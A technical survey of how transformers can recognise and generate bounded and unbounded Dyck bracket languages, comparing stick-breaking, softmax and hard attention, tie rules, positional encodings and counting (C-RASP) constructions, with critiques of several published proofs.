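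For brackets, the score needs only content and a threshold:

$$s_{ij} = a\,\bigl[\,20D^2\,\mathbf{c}(d(i))\cdot\mathbf{c}(d(j)) + 2\,o_j - 20D^2 - 1\,\bigr].$$

This score equals a for every open bracket at the right depth and at most −a for everything else. There is no recency term. At position 5 of the running example with a = 5, the `[` at position 3 gets 99.3% of the attention, the `(` at position 4 gets almost none, and position 1 gets less than 1%. The rule excludes position i itself, which suits recognition because a close bracket must match an earlier open bracket. In generation, an open bracket is itself the top of the stack, so the feed-forward network has to use that bracket's type.

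Mismatches still break off a little each. In a string that begins with `[` and continues with 499 copies of `()`, the head must pass 498 close brackets of depth 1 to reach the `[` from position 999. Each takes a fraction of about e^(−a). With a = 5, only 3.5% of the stick is left at the end, whereas a = 10 leaves 97.8%. The following table gives the share of attention on the right bracket under each rule, for D = 2:

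| Rule | `()[()`, n = 6 | 498 closed pairs, then `[()`, n = 1,000 | `[`, then 499 closed pairs, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, original scores | 52% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Softmax, recency of 1.5 per position | 27% | 27% | 0% |
| Softmax, all scores times 3n | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Stick-breaking, a = 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 3.5% |
| Stick-breaking, a = 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Stick-breaking thus needs a sharpness that grows like log n, whereas softmax needs a factor of n. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) proves a bound of this kind. If queries and keys are made of +1s and −1s, and the threshold lies between an exact match and the nearest mismatch, stick-breaking differs from a perfect latest-match lookup by at most 2ne^(−a) times the largest value. Hahn's bound concerns softmax, so the two results don't conflict.

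The leakage also appears in trained models. Brösamle trained tiny two-layer networks on strings of eight pairs to recall which symbol had followed which. The stick-breaking version still worked with a few hundred pairs, and it mostly worked with up to 4,096 when its small match probabilities were set to zero at test time.

#### What these rules gain and cost

The test closest to a stack stored as an array comes from Tan and colleagues. Their strings assign values to variables, then repeatedly query a variable and reassign it, so the model has to find the latest assignment. Two-layer stick-breaking models handled up to 192 variables, the largest number tested, while softmax models with rotary positional encodings handled up to 128. In a smaller softmax model they inspected, the head attended to a variable's first assignment instead of its latest. Stick-breaking was slower to train, with a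 model of about one billion parameters processing 21 billion tokens a day, compared with 29.5 billion for an optimised softmax implementation.

Csordás and colleagues tested nested structure more directly, on bracketed sums and products modulo 10. Their network trained on expressions up to 5 operations deep and reached 98% accuracy at depths 7 and 8, where none of the other models they tried did well. This result was not due to geometric attention alone, since the network also has a copy gate that lets a position stay unchanged until its inputs are ready. On a separate task of chained table lookups, geometric attention without the gate reached only about 16% accuracy on longer inputs, while the two together reached 100%. They also found it crucial to add a learned term that distinguishes left from right.

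Brösamle's own rule removes the approximation. At test time, a head returns the value of the latest earlier position whose binary key equals the query exactly, or zero if there is none. A binary depth and an openness bit would be enough for the matching head. But a network of only such heads couldn't count depth by averaging, so the first layer would have to keep ordinary attention. Training is also harder because an exact comparison gives no gradient, so Brösamle trains with stick-breaking and gradually sharpens it. The resulting language models perform only as well as softmax models with 55 to 57% as many parameters, and about a tenth of the heads in the largest one never find a match. A 77-million-parameter model that kept stick-breaking, with ordinary queries and keys, did slightly better than softmax, so stick-breaking itself doesn't explain the gap.

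#### Removing closed brackets instead

A head can also discard brackets when they close, which leaves fewer candidates to choose from. Liu (2026), in *First Passage Attention*, adds a penalty to the softmax score that depends on what happened between the two positions:

$$b_{ij} = \beta\,\min\Bigl(0,\ \min_{j<m\le i}\varphi_m - \psi_j\Bigr).$$

The network learns a running quantity φ and a level ψ for each key. A key keeps its full score until φ falls below its level, and then loses β times the furthest φ has fallen below that level so far. If φ and ψ are both the nesting depth, an open bracket at depth d is not penalised until the depth falls to d − 1, which is exactly when it closes. In the running example, the `(` at position 1 is penalised from position 2 on, and the `(` at position 4 from position 5 on. The `[` at position 3 is the only open bracket without a penalty.

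The penalty doesn't apply to any bracket on the stack, so the head still needs a way to favour the top one. A bonus for greater depth, which an earlier layer can supply, does this as long as β outweighs it. The head also needs the openness term to rule out close brackets. None of these quantities has to grow in proportion to n, because the head now uses depth instead of recency to pick out the top bracket.

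Liu trained single heads on sequences of pushes and pops and supervised the attention weights directly. A run counted as a success if the head ranked every surviving key above every removed one in at least 90% of test sequences. First Passage Attention succeeded in 14 of 15 runs, and one-layer softmax succeeded in none. Liu stresses that the comparison is limited to one layer, since a few softmax layers can compute depth. First Passage Attention failed in every run of a standard recall task that softmax always solved, until Liu removed the penalty from the first layer.

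### Normalising after attention

*Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary softmax and rescales the attention block's output. Averaging over s positions divides each position's contribution by s. Normalising the output can restore the contribution's size, just as the two-layer construction recovers depth from d(i)/i.

Normalisation works when the softmax average points in the right direction but is too small. Suppose a head stores `[` as +1 and `(` as −1. In the running example, the softmax output is about +0.05, and normalising this coordinate alone gives +1, which is correct. In the string with 498 closed pairs before `[()`, the output is −0.99, and normalising it gives −1, which is still the wrong bracket. Normalisation can therefore repair the counting layer, but it can't correct a matching head's output once closed brackets outweigh the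 right one.

Zsámboki and colleagues tested the idea on Dyck-(8,10) with 100 two-layer transformers, each with four heads, 64 coordinates per position and rotary positional encodings. They trained on strings of up to 700 symbols, for 100,000 batches of 64, and drew settings such as the learning rate at random, so that the comparison didn't depend on one well-tuned configuration. They compared four arrangements:

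- pre-norm, which normalises the input of each attention and feed-forward block
- post-norm, which normalises the running vector after each block has added its output
- peri-norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each block, and the input to the final prediction
- peri-norm with an additional normalisation of the initial symbol vectors.

The measure was total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap. On strings longer than those in training, the arrangements that normalise after attention had lower distances than pre-norm. In tests with other numbers of bracket types and other depth limits, the peri-norm arrangements did best and pre-norm did worst. The paper plots these results but gives no table of distances.

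The scores come from each model's best checkpoint, so they reflect the best performance reached during training rather than the final performance. They also measure only the predictions, and the bracket experiments don't show whether the improvement comes from better counting in the first layer or a sharper lookup in the second.

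## What the constructions assume about positional encodings

The matching head's recency term comes from the positional encoding i/n, which Yao and colleagues supply with the input. The proofs use several properties of this encoding, some of which are unnecessary.

### What i/n provides

The networks of Yao and colleagues receive the following encodings:

| Network | Encodings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
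| Layer-per-level, recognition | i/n | find the nearest uncancelled bracket on each side |
| Layer-per-level, generation | i/n, i, n | the same, and leave room for close brackets |
| Two-layer, generation | i/n, plus 1/i unless a head computes it | find the latest match, and leave room for close brackets |
| Three-layer, recognition | i/n, plus 1/i unless a head computes it | find the latest match |
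| Two-layer, unlimited nesting | i/n³, i/n, n | find the latest match, leave room for close brackets, and form the depth code |

All five networks need a number that increases with position. Hard attention only compares scores, so any other increasing sequence would select the same bracket, as long as its total rise is too small to outweigh the match bit or the depth and openness terms. Such an encoding can also replace a rule for breaking ties. *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) turns average-hard attention into rightmost attention by adding j/(2n) to the scores, and into leftmost attention by subtracting it. When the scores come from comparing whole numbers, the added term shrinks to j/(2n³), much as the recency term does when nesting is unlimited.

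The number also has its own coordinate. In the formal definition, Yao and colleagues add the encoding to the symbol's vector, but the symbol's vector is 0 in that coordinate, so nothing mixes. Suppose instead that one coordinate held the sum of the openness bit and j/n. The counting head, which averages 2o − 1, would then return

$$\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j\le i}\left[2\left(o_j+\frac{j}{n}\right)-1\right]=\frac{d(i)}{i}+\frac{i+1}{n}.$$

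At position 5 of the running example `()[()]`, this gives 1.2 instead of 0.2. The depth is wrong everywhere unless another coordinate lets the network subtract the extra term.

The encoding i/n takes n different values, so it needs about log₂ n bits. Common hardware formats can be too imprecise for this. Between 1/2 and 1, numbers in the 16-bit format bfloat16 are 1/256 apart. In a string of 1,000 symbols, about four neighbouring positions in the second half would share each value, and the head could no longer identify the last of them.

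### When the length is not yet known

A recogniser receives the whole string at once, so it can use the length n from the start, but the final length isn't available to a generator while it is still producing symbols. If n stands for the length of the prefix so far, each new symbol changes every earlier encoding. In the running example, the `[` at position 3 has the encoding 3/5 after five symbols and 3/6 after six. The model would have to recompute the vectors at all earlier positions, which defeats the purpose of using only future masking. If it kept the old vectors, each position i would keep the encoding i/i = 1 from when it was the newest, and the recency term would be the same everywhere.

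Yao and colleagues therefore treat n as an upper bound on the length of the strings to be generated. The encodings then stay fixed, but the rule that leaves room for close brackets also enforces the bound. A network with this rule generates only strings of up to n symbols, whereas Dyck-(k,D) has no longest string. Dropping the rule fits the definition of generation better. The bound then matters only for the recency term, and the matching head even tolerates strings of up to twice that length, because depth and openness leave a gap of 2. (The layer-per-level generator has the same rule, but the printed formula is wrong. It compares i with c + n, where c is the depth, instead of comparing i + c with n. It also joins this test to the depth test with "or", so it would forbid open brackets only when both limits apply.)

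An alternative recency term, −1/j from *The Transformer Cookbook*, needs no bound on string length because its value at a given position stays the same as the string grows. However, its values at neighbouring positions quickly get closer together as j increases. Two open brackets at the same depth can be two positions apart, and −1/j then separates them by about 2/j². With D = 2, 32-bit rounding can erase that difference from about position 500 on, whereas j/n works for strings of more than 100,000 symbols.

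Another solution uses the number 1/i, which the first layer of the two-layer construction already has. If the key contains j and the query contains 1/i, their product contributes j/i to the score:

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\;\mathbf{c}(d(i))\cdot\mathbf{c}(d(j)) \;+\; \frac{j}{i} \;+\; 2\,o_j .$$

For visible positions this term is at most 1, so the earlier inequalities all hold with i in place of n. The keys can stay the same, and the margin between two candidates is at least 2/i. The encoding is now the plain position j, which still needs about log n bits.

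### A lower bound on precision

Even Dyck-(k,2) would need these bits under the precision theorem of Yao and colleagues. Their intuition is that a vector whose precision grows more slowly than log n can't represent n positions uniquely.

The proof adapts Hahn's method of fixing a few input symbols so that every head attends to them. It fixes only adjacent matched pairs and blocks of four such as `[()]`, so the depth never exceeds 2. Layer by layer, the proof aims to make each position's vector depend only on the symbol at that position.

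If the encoding has p bits, at most (2k + 2)2^p different vectors can enter the first layer, since there are 2k bracket symbols plus the start and end tokens. If N different vectors can enter a layer with 3H heads, at most N^(3H+1) can leave it. For each head and each possible query, the proof then ranks the possible vectors by attention score, breaking ties arbitrarily, to form a priority list. Working down the list, it places a few matched brackets so that the head either attends to a symbol that is already fixed or moves on to a vector lower in the list. At the end of the list, the unfixed symbols no longer affect what the head returns.

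For a fixed number of layers, heads and bracket types, the number of fixed symbols grows no faster than 2^(cp), where c is a constant. If p grows more slowly than log n, the number of fixed symbols is eventually less than n/100. The other 99% of the string can then contain an error that never affects the network's answer.

This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' theorem that masked hard-attention networks without positional encodings recognise exactly the star-free languages, which include every Dyck-(k,D). As described earlier, such networks need only a constant number of bits, and the lemma behind the lower bound is false. Yang and colleagues don't say which step of its proof fails.

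### How a tie rule supplies order

A single head is enough to refute the lemma. It gives every position the same score, excludes the current position and all later ones, and breaks ties by choosing the rightmost position, so at position i it always returns the symbol at position i − 1. The B-RASP bracket program begins with a head of this kind, which tests whether the previous symbol is `(`.

According to the lemma, fixing a small number of symbols would make the output at each position depend only on that position's own symbol. Here the output at position i also depends on the symbol at i − 1, so every symbol except the last would have to be fixed. The priority list fails because all symbols have the same score. If the list happens to put `(` ahead of `)`, the head in the proof returns `(` whenever one has already occurred, but the actual head returns the most recent symbol.

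The same objection to the theorem applies under the leftmost rule, because Yao and colleagues also allow past masking, and a head with past masking and constant scores then returns the symbol at i + 1. Their definition of hard attention doesn't specify a tie rule, and their networks didn't need one to find brackets, since i/n already distinguishes the candidates.

The other proof depends on ties throughout. Yang and colleagues translate each formula of linear temporal logic into attention steps. To evaluate "φ since ψ" at position i, a head finds the latest earlier position where φ is false or ψ is true, and returns the value of ψ there. If ψ is true at that position, φ has held at every position in between, so the formula is true. If ψ is false there, φ failed after the last time ψ was true, so the formula is false. All qualifying positions score 1, so the tie rule alone selects the latest.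 The mask and the tie rule provide the network with order, and neither takes up any bits in the stored vectors.

The intuition behind the lower bound is sound for networks without masks. Yang and colleagues point out that if encodings come from a finite set, two positions in a long enough string share an encoding. Swapping the symbols at those two positions doesn't change an unmasked network's output, so the network can't even check that all the a's in a string come before all the b's.

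#### What the encoding-free result requires

Future masking with the rightmost rule is enough to recognize every star-free language, provided the network's output is read at the last position. The bracket program uses both masks, so an equivalent program that attends only to the left must exist. But it may be much larger, since Altabaa and colleagues note that rewriting a formula to refer only to earlier positions can make it exponentially longer.

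The mask also has to be strict, meaning that no position can attend to itself. Otherwise, the rightmost rule makes a head with constant scores return its own position, which adds no new information. Yang and colleagues prove that without strict masks, these networks recognise only the star-free languages in which repeating a symbol next to itself never affects whether a string belongs to the language. Brackets don't have this property, since `()` is correct and `(()` isn't. Standard language models let each position attend to itself. The two-layer construction can still work in this case because the openness bit rules out the current close bracket. In the layer-per-level network, an uncancelled bracket that could attend to itself would always be its own nearest uncancelled bracket, even with i/n available.

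A network that uses softmax attention without positional encodings can't distinguish `(` from `((` at the start of a string. In a run of open brackets, every visible symbol is the same, so the weighted average is the same at every position. A start token fixes this because its share of the average shrinks as the run grows.

### Leftmost and rightmost ties

The tie rule long looked like a mere convention. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022), for instance, defines hard attention with the leftmost rule. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, proved that the choice changes what a network can recognise. They consider strict masks, a fixed number of bits and no positional encodings:

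| Masking | Leftmost position wins | Rightmost position wins |
|---|---|---|
| Future | a smaller class, without bounded nesting | all star-free languages |
| Past | all star-free languages | a smaller class, without bounded nesting |

Under future masking, rightmost heads can simulate a leftmost head in two steps. To find the earliest position that meets a condition, one head marks every position after a qualifying one. The earliest qualifying position is then the only qualifying position without a mark, so a second head can select it under any tie rule. Leftmost heads can't simulate rightmost heads, because no leftmost head can read the previous symbol at every position. That would require a single condition that, for every i, only position i − 1 meets among the positions before i.

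Jerad and colleagues show that the languages of the leftmost, future-masked networks are exactly those that a partially ordered automaton can recognise. This is a finite-state machine that can stay in a state but can never return to one it has left. Such a machine can't check even brackets that are never nested. As it reads `()()()...`, it can change state only a limited number of times, so eventually neither `(` nor `)` changes its state. After that, it is in the same state whether the string has just completed a pair, and is balanced, or has one more `(`, and isn't, so it must accept both strings or reject both.

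A restricted version of the lower bound still holds. Suppose no head gives two different vectors the same score. Tied positions then hold identical vectors, so it doesn't matter which one the head returns, and the leftmost and rightmost rules give the same network. Such a network can't recognise bounded nesting with future masking and no positional encodings, by the result on leftmost ties. The proof by Yao and colleagues treats every network as if it were of this kind.

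Softmax networks with fixed precision and strict future masking also belong to the smaller class. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that they match the same fragment of temporal logic, whose formulas can only express whether something happened earlier, not what happened most recently. Letting positions attend to themselves weakens these networks further, and they can no longer recognise the strings that begin with `bb`. In the paper's experiments, a strictly masked transformer trained on that language averaged 96.3% accuracy and reached 100% at best.

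Without positional encodings, a fixed-precision softmax network can't recognise Dyck-(k,D). The two-layer construction avoids this limit because its precision grows with log n and its keys contain j/n. Jerad and colleagues connect the limit with the observation that transformers often fail to recall the latest of several values written to memory. They suggest that encodings such as ALiBi, which favour recent positions, may succeed partly because they approximate the rightmost rule.

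### Trained networks with different encodings

#### Twice the training length

In 2021, Yao and colleagues tested whether trained transformers need an encoding like i/n. They trained the networks on about two million symbols of Dyck-(8,10), in strings of up to 700 symbols, and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. The networks had one attention head per layer, 30 coordinates per position and between one and ten layers. Each used one of three encodings: the sines and cosines of the original transformer, a learned vector for each position, or the number i/6000. The last is the upper-bound version of i/n, since 6,000 is well above the length of the longest test string.

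On strings of the training lengths, all three encodings gave near-perfect accuracy with two or more layers. On the longer strings, only i/6000 did, even when the networks had ten layers. The researchers then trained two-layer networks with i/6000 on 16 languages, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits from 3 to 15. Accuracy exceeded 99.9% at the training lengths and 94% at up to twice those lengths.

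The learned encoding was bound to fail, because training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond 700. Yao and colleagues likewise attribute the failure of sines and cosines to the network not having experienced those positions. That can't be the whole reason, because the network with the i/6000 encoding handled values up to 0.233 after seeing none above 0.117 in training.

The sine and cosine vectors also contained almost the same number. With 30 coordinates, the slowest sine in the original formula is about sin(i/5,400), which rises in nearly a straight line up to position 1,400. The network received this sine along with 29 faster or shifted waves, all added to the symbol's vector, so it could learn to rely on patterns that hold only up to position 700. The experiment both replaced the waves with a single number and gave that number its own coordinate, so it doesn't show which change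 mattered more.

The advantage didn't carry over to ordinary text. When Yao and colleagues trained two models to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles, the validation loss was 1.55 with the single number and 1.31 with learned encodings (lower is better). In models that predict the next word, leaving out the encoding gave the same loss curves as learning it. They attribute this to the positional information that causal masking provides.

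#### Eight times the training length

In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues published a broader test. In one experiment, they trained and tested a four-layer network on strings of the same length. The network used rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to position, and it learned Dyck-(2,4) at every size they tried, up to 256 bracket pairs. So a small transformer can represent and learn a solution for strings of 512 brackets when it trains on strings of that length.

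For length generalisation, they trained on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested on up to 256 pairs. They combined three network sizes with nine ways of handling position, for a total of 27 configurations, and trained each with five random seeds:

- no encoding, with or without a start token of its own
- sines and cosines added to the symbol vectors
- rotary encodings, and a variant called YaRN that rescales them for longer inputs
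- three kinds of learned relative encoding, which depend on the distance between two positions
- ALiBi's fixed penalty on distance.

None of the 27 configurations generalised to 256 pairs on Dyck-(2,4). With a single bracket type and no depth limit, one seed of one configuration generalised to that length. That configuration used a start token and no positional encoding, so the result is consistent with a network that only counts brackets.

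#### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Dyck-(8,10) | Dyck-(2,4) |
| Longest training string | 700 symbols | 64 brackets |
| Longest test string | 1,400 symbols | 512 brackets |
| Training data | 2 million symbols, up to 100 passes | about 340,000 symbols, 32 passes |
| Encodings | sine and cosine, learned, i/6000 | nine, including sine and cosine but not i/n |
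| A success is | the right type for one close bracket | the right set of legal symbols after every prefix of a string |

The 2026 language is simpler, but the test is much stricter. Yao and colleagues tested only positions where a close bracket comes next. They counted a prediction as correct if the right type received more than 80% of the probability given to close brackets. A network could therefore score perfectly without predicting when the depth limit forbids an open bracket or when the string may end. Altabaa and colleagues required networks to get all of this right at every position, and called a length solved only if at least 90% of strings were entirely correct.

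This difference has a large effect on long strings. A string of 256 pairs requires 513 predictions, so if errors were independent, a network would need 99.98% accuracy per prediction to get 90% of strings right. Under the same assumption, a network that chose the right type for 99.9% of close brackets would be nearly perfect by the 2021 measure, but it would get all 256 right in only 77% of strings and fail the 2026 test even if it made no other mistakes.

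The results are therefore consistent, and sines and cosines failed to generalise in both. Neither group tested whether i/6000 would pass the stricter test at eight times the training length. Anyone who tries this should check the number format, because Altabaa and colleagues trained partly in bfloat16, which would round some neighbouring values of i/n to the same number on their longest strings.

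In another of their tasks, a network had to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and return the symbol after it. Five of the 27 configurations generalised from sequences of length 32 to length 256, which suggests that finding the latest match isn't the main obstacle. But the sequences used only four distinct symbols, so the match was on average four positions back, however long the sequence. A bracket's partner can be at the other end of the string, with hundreds of closed brackets of the same depth in between.

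## Checking types by counting, without looking up a bracket

A matching head is enough to check bracket types, but a network doesn't need one when nesting depth is limited. It can instead keep a running count of each bracket type at each depth, without looking up any individual bracket. Altabaa and colleagues prove that these counts are enough to recognise Dyck-(k,D) for every k and D.

The network is written as a program in C-RASP, a counting version of RASP defined in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). Each position holds true-or-false values and whole numbers. The only operation that moves information between positions counts how many positions, up to and including the current one, meet a condition. An attention head with equal weights can do this, as in the first layer of the two-layer construction. It divides every count at a given position by the same number, which doesn't change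 how the counts compare.

### Tallies for each type and level

A bracket's level is the depth that the RASP bracket program counts just after it if it is an open bracket, or just before it if it is a close bracket.

1. Count the open and close brackets so far and subtract, which gives the depth d(i).
2. For each type and each level ℓ from 1 to D, mark the open brackets of that type where d(i) = ℓ and the close brackets of that type where d(i) = ℓ − 1.
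3. Count the marked open brackets and the marked close brackets over every prefix.
4. Record an error at position i if d(i) is below 0 or above D, or if close brackets outnumber open brackets for any type at any level.
5. Count the errors. Accept at the last position if there are none and the depth is 0.

Steps 1, 3 and 5 need one attention layer each. The other two only compare values within a position.

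The table shows the balance (open brackets minus close brackets) for D = 2 on the running example `()[()]` and the incorrect string `()[())`, which differ only in the last symbol. The balance for square brackets at level 2 stays at 0 throughout.

| Position | Symbol | Level | Round, level 1 | Square, level 1 | Round, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `)` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
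| 3 | `[` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | `)` | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, correct string | `]` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, incorrect string | `)` | 1 | **−1** | 1 | 0 |

The program rejects `()[())` because level 1 now has two round close brackets and only one round open bracket.

The proof relies on open and close brackets alternating at each level, as long as the depth stays between 0 and D. An open bracket at level ℓ raises the depth from ℓ − 1 to ℓ, so a close bracket at level ℓ must come before the next open bracket at that level. The first close bracket at a level therefore matches the first open bracket there, the second matches the second, and so on.

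In a correct string, every close bracket has the same type as its partner, so no balance falls below 0. If an incorrect string passes all the depth tests, at least one close bracket differs in type from its partner. The first such bracket takes the balance of its own type to −1, because the earlier pairs at that level cancel out and its partner counts towards another type.

The program has to check every prefix because later symbols can hide an error. In `(][)`, all the balances are 0 at the end, but the square balance is −1 after position 2. With only one type of bracket, the tallies are unnecessary. A program in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) handles depth 4 by checking a lower and an upper bound on the depth at every position.

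### Reading the stack from the tallies

Altabaa and colleagues state their result for recognition, but the same tallies support generation. After a valid prefix of depth d ≥ 1, every completed pair at level d has cancelled out, and the one remaining open bracket is the top of the stack. Its type is the only one with a balance of 1 at that level. A close bracket is legal if its type has a balance of 1 at level d, an open bracket is legal if d is below D, and the end symbol is legal if d is 0. Like the two-layer construction, this takes two attention layers.

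The balances describe the whole stack. After position 4 of the running example, the square balance at level 1 and the round balance at level 2 are both 1, which corresponds to the stack `[(`. The counting construction stores the full stack at every position, while the matching head retrieves only the top.

The counting construction doesn't need a recency term or a tie rule. The matching head fails with softmax on the string of 498 closed pairs followed by `[()`. For that string, the level 1 tallies contain 498 round open brackets, 498 round close brackets and one square open bracket, so the round balance is 0 and the square balance is 1.

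Checking types by counting depends on closed brackets cancelling exactly. Altabaa and colleagues prove that counting can't find the latest match in general. No C-RASP program can solve their latest-match task when the alphabet has at least four symbols, yet some of their trained networks generalised to longer sequences on this task.

### The cost of tallies

The attention in this network is simple, with equal weights and no positional encoding. But at position i, a balance of 1 becomes 1/i, which the network must distinguish from 0. Altabaa and colleagues describe two known ways to turn C-RASP programs into transformers. One uses unlimited precision and layer normalisation. The other uses a fixed number of bits for everything except the sums inside attention. If the network rounded those sums too, the limit on fixed-precision softmax networks described earlier would apply.

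The program's main drawback is its width, which is proportional to k times D, while the lookup needs about log k numbers per position. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a transformer that runs a C-RASP program needs a width of about twice the number of variables, although a denser encoding might need less. For 128 types and D = 10, the program has 1,280 combinations of type and level. Each has two marks, two counts and an error test, which makes 6,400 variables and a width of about 12,800. The lookup stores a 7-bit type code (8 bits if the start token needs its own code) and a few other numbers.

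The network can avoid the factor k by keeping a balance for each possible value of each bit in the type code, instead of one for each type. If a close bracket has the wrong type, its code differs from its partner's in at least one bit. At that level, more close brackets than open ones then share the close bracket's value for that bit, so the same test detects the error. With 128 types, seven bits are enough, and each level needs 14 balances instead of 128. The total for D = 10 falls from 1,280 to 140, but it still grows with D.

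#### An exponential gap

Altabaa and colleagues show that some growth is unavoidable, using a task in which a network reads a list of items, each with a different key and a value of +1 or −1, and then has to return the value for a given key. The keys are all the m-dimensional vectors with entries ±1, so there are L = 2^m items.

Suppose a C-RASP program uses s counts. Once it has read the list, the list can affect the answer only through the values of those counts. Each count is between 0 and L, so there are at most (L + 1)^s combinations. The program must distinguish all 2^L ways of assigning values to the keys, since any two of them require different answers for some key. Therefore

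$$(L+1)^s \ge 2^L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge \frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)}.$$

For m = 10, that is at least 103 counts. A single softmax head solves the same task with a width of m + 2, or 12. Its score is the dot product of the two keys times ½ ln(3m), so each coordinate in which the keys differ divides an item's weight by 3m. The correct item gets at least 41% of the attention. The query position gets the same share but has the value 0, and all the other items together get at most 17%, so the average has the correct sign.

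A similar bound applies to transformers whose attention weights are always equal. With r layers and p-bit numbers, their width must be at least 2^m/(r(p + m)). An earlier result showed that C-RASP can simulate any fixed-precision softmax transformer without positional encodings, layer for layer. The simulation keeps separate counts for every possible query vector, and the bound shows that an exponential increase in size is sometimes necessary.

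Altabaa and colleagues also trained networks on the task with 4 to 64 items. Softmax networks reached 100% accuracy in every run, even with one layer and a width of m + 2. With equal weights, a four-layer network of width 256 solved the task for 4 items, but its accuracy fell to about 55% for 64 items, where guessing gives 50%. The bound probably doesn't explain this failure, because for 64 items it requires only 11 counts, and a simple program needs only 64. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may also lie in training.

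#### The same bound for brackets

Each key in this task occurs only once, so the head doesn't have to prefer the latest match. The counting argument nevertheless carries over to brackets. A prefix of D open brackets can produce k^D different stacks, and for any two of them, some sequence of close brackets completes one correctly but not the other. A C-RASP program for Dyck-(k,D) therefore needs

$$s \ge \frac{D\,\log_2 k}{\log_2(D+1)}$$

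counts. With two types, this is the earlier bound with D in place of L, since a stack of D brackets stores D bits. For 128 types and D = 10, the program needs at least 21 counts.

If nesting has no limit, no fixed number of counts is enough. A prefix of n/2 open brackets of two types can produce 2^(n/2) different stacks, while s counts can take at most (n/2 + 1)^s combinations of values, which is far fewer when n is large. Altabaa and colleagues give a related argument based on how many bits one party must send another to check that their bit strings are equal. Dyck-1 needs only one count because the depth describes the whole stack. A lookup doesn't have this limit for any number of types, because the types remain in the string and the head can retrieve the one it needs.

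### A lookup without positional encodings

A lookup can also work without positional encodings. In *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, Hayakawa and Sato (2024) still search by depth and recency but compute positions from the start token and the future mask. Their networks, which are for Dyck-k without a depth limit, use three layers for generation and five for recognition, with one head per layer and a width proportional to log k.

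In the first layer, the head gives the start token a score of a and every other symbol 0. Position i attends to the start token and i other symbols, so softmax gives the start token a share of e^a/(e^a + i) and the others a total of i/(e^a + i). Normalising this pair to unit length cancels the common denominator and leaves a vector at angle φ(i) = arctan(i/e^a), which increases with position.

The second layer encodes depth in the same way, with the angle θ(d) = arctan(d/e^a). The third encodes d + 1, the value needed to match a close bracket with its open bracket. When a = 0, both layers use the directions that the layer-norm hash is based on.

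In the fourth layer, a close bracket at position i gives an open bracket at position j a score proportional to

$$C\cos\bigl(\theta(d(i)+1)-\theta(d(j))\bigr) - \sin\bigl(\varphi(i)-\varphi(j)\bigr).$$

The cosine is largest when the depths match, and the sine term favours nearer brackets. A penalty rules out close brackets, and an adjustment makes the start token count as a match at every depth. The start token is the farthest candidate, so it scores highest only if there is no matching open bracket. It has no type, so in that case the comparison returns an error.

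In the fifth layer, the last position attends to the start token if there are no errors and to an error otherwise. The network accepts if there are no errors and the depth is 0.

The generator skips the third and fifth layers and searches for the current depth instead. At position 5 of the running example, with a = 0 and C = 20, the `[` at position 3 scores 19.88, the closed `(` at position 1 scores 19.45, the start token scores 19.02, and the `(` at position 4 scores 18.93. The generator has to omit the recogniser's term that sends every open bracket to the start token, because an open bracket is itself the stack top.

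Hayakawa and Sato also use a stricter definition of generation than Yao and colleagues. The network must approximate a given probability distribution over the next symbol as closely as desired, including different probabilities for different bracket types.

#### Gaps in the proof

The proof requires a constant C so large that the penalty for a bracket at the wrong depth always exceeds what it can gain from recency, but no constant is large enough for every depth. When a = 0 and a string begins with d open brackets followed by many closed pairs, the stack top is at position d. Its advantage on depth over the latest open bracket, one level deeper, is only about C/(2d⁴), while its disadvantage on recency approaches 1/d. C must therefore be about 2d³, or two million for d = 100.

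So any fixed choice of weights works only up to some depth, although the theorem sets no limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's recency term, built from reciprocals of positions, shrinks as fast as the gap between depths and would remove this limit, but it requires more heads. Hayakawa and Sato acknowledge that they assume infinite precision and sometimes use very large numbers. They also treat softmax as hard attention in the lookup.

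The preprint's type comparison also needs a small repair. For one bracket type, the type code has no bits, so the network accepts `)(`. For two types, an unmatched close bracket gets an error value of exactly 0 instead of a negative number, so it ties with the start token in the last layer. A code of at least two bits fixes both cases.

#### Layers, width and the start token

The extra layers aren't essential. The heads in the first three layers use only the input symbols, so they could work in parallel if the network normalised their outputs separately. Generation would then take two layers, and recognition would take three.

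| | Counting | Lookup with a depth limit | Lookup by Yao and colleagues, no limit | Lookup by Hayakawa and Sato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers for generation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Layers for recognition | 3 | 3 | no construction given | 5 |
| Attention | equal weights | averaging, then hard | averaging, then hard | averaging, then hard |
| Positional encoding | none | i/n | i/n³, i/n and n | none |
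| Width | order of kD, or D log k with bit tallies | order of log k | order of log k | order of log k |

The width of log k is possible because at most one type of close bracket is legal at any position. Hayakawa and Sato compare Dyck-k with a language in which each type only has to balance separately, so `([)]` is correct. In that language, any combination of types may be open after a prefix, and the network has to track which ones. They prove that generating it requires a width of at least order k/log k.

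The start token is harder to replace. Without it, Hayakawa and Sato can build a substitute signal only when the first two symbols differ. The resulting generator has seven layers and covers only strings that begin this way. The recogniser has nine layers and is correct with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

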